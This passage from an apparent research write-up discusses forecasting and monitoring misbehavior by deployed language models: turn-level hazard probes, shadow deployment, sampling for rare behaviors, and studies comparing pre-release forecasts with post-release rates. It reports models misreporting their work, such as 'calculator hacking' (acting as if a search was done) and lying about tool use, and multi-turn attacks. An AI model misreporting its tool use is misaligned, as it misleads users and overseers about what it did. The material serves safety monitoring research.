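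Here h_t is the hazard at turn t, and α_t is a separate constant for each turn. If β is above zero, the score adds information that the turn number doesn't provide. This matters because harmful requests come late in the conversation in many attack sets.

These calculations assume that conversations that end early would have had the same risk as those that continue. Attackers may give up because the model keeps refusing, in which case the 27% estimate would be too high.

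Forecasts are harder to check when the system acts on them. If the system blocks a reply, nobody sees whether it would have been harmful. If a warning persuades the user to stop, a correct forecast counts as a false alarm. Running the probe without acting on it, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment, avoids both problems, but then the probe doesn't protect users. To check forecasts of the next reply, the operator can let the model finish a blocked reply without showing it to the user, and have the judge label it. This isn't enough for forecasts several turns ahead, because the user never reacts to the hidden reply. The operator could instead use a simulated user, or ignore a random share of alarms about minor harms and see what follows.

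Rare behaviors require very large samples. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior with a true rate of 0.003%, but one case is far too few to score a forecaster. To reduce the labeling, one can label every conversation with a high probe score and a random 1% of the rest, counting each conversation in the random sample 100 times. The estimate of how many cases the probe misses is still imprecise, because each harmful reply in the random sample represents about 100.

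Operators also need new labels after every model update, because an update can change the model's replies, what users write in response, and the probe's scores. They may need to recalibrate even without an update. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior typically varied more within a GPT-5-series deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

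### Forecasts of misbehavior after a release

Williams and colleagues provide the clearest case of a laboratory comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model labeled the replies, and the share with each kind of misbehavior was the forecast. After release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments.

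Their method was good at predicting large changes. For types of harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted 12 of 13 increases and decreases, while tests with prompts that had previously caused misbehavior predicted only seven of them. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which they fixed forecasts before looking at the outcomes, they could not show that it beat the simplest baseline, persistence, which here assumes that each rate across the whole population of users stays the same as for the previous model. The method did better than this baseline on 11 of 20 types of misbehavior but slightly worse on average.

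The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment, so that the conversations came from the right users. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was that the test environment, including the model's tools, differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

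Sheahan and Carroll applied the same method to public WildChat conversations, which outside researchers could also do. Their predictions for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for six types of agentic misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. WildChat has few agentic conversations, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

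Both studies forecast rates over all users rather than the outcome of a particular conversation. They generate only the next reply, and neither uses activations. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. More turns might still help forecast a single conversation, because errors in individual conversations can cancel out in an average rate. A laboratory could use the same setup to test a pre-generation probe at horizon 0 by saving the activations at the last prompt token before the model writes each new reply.
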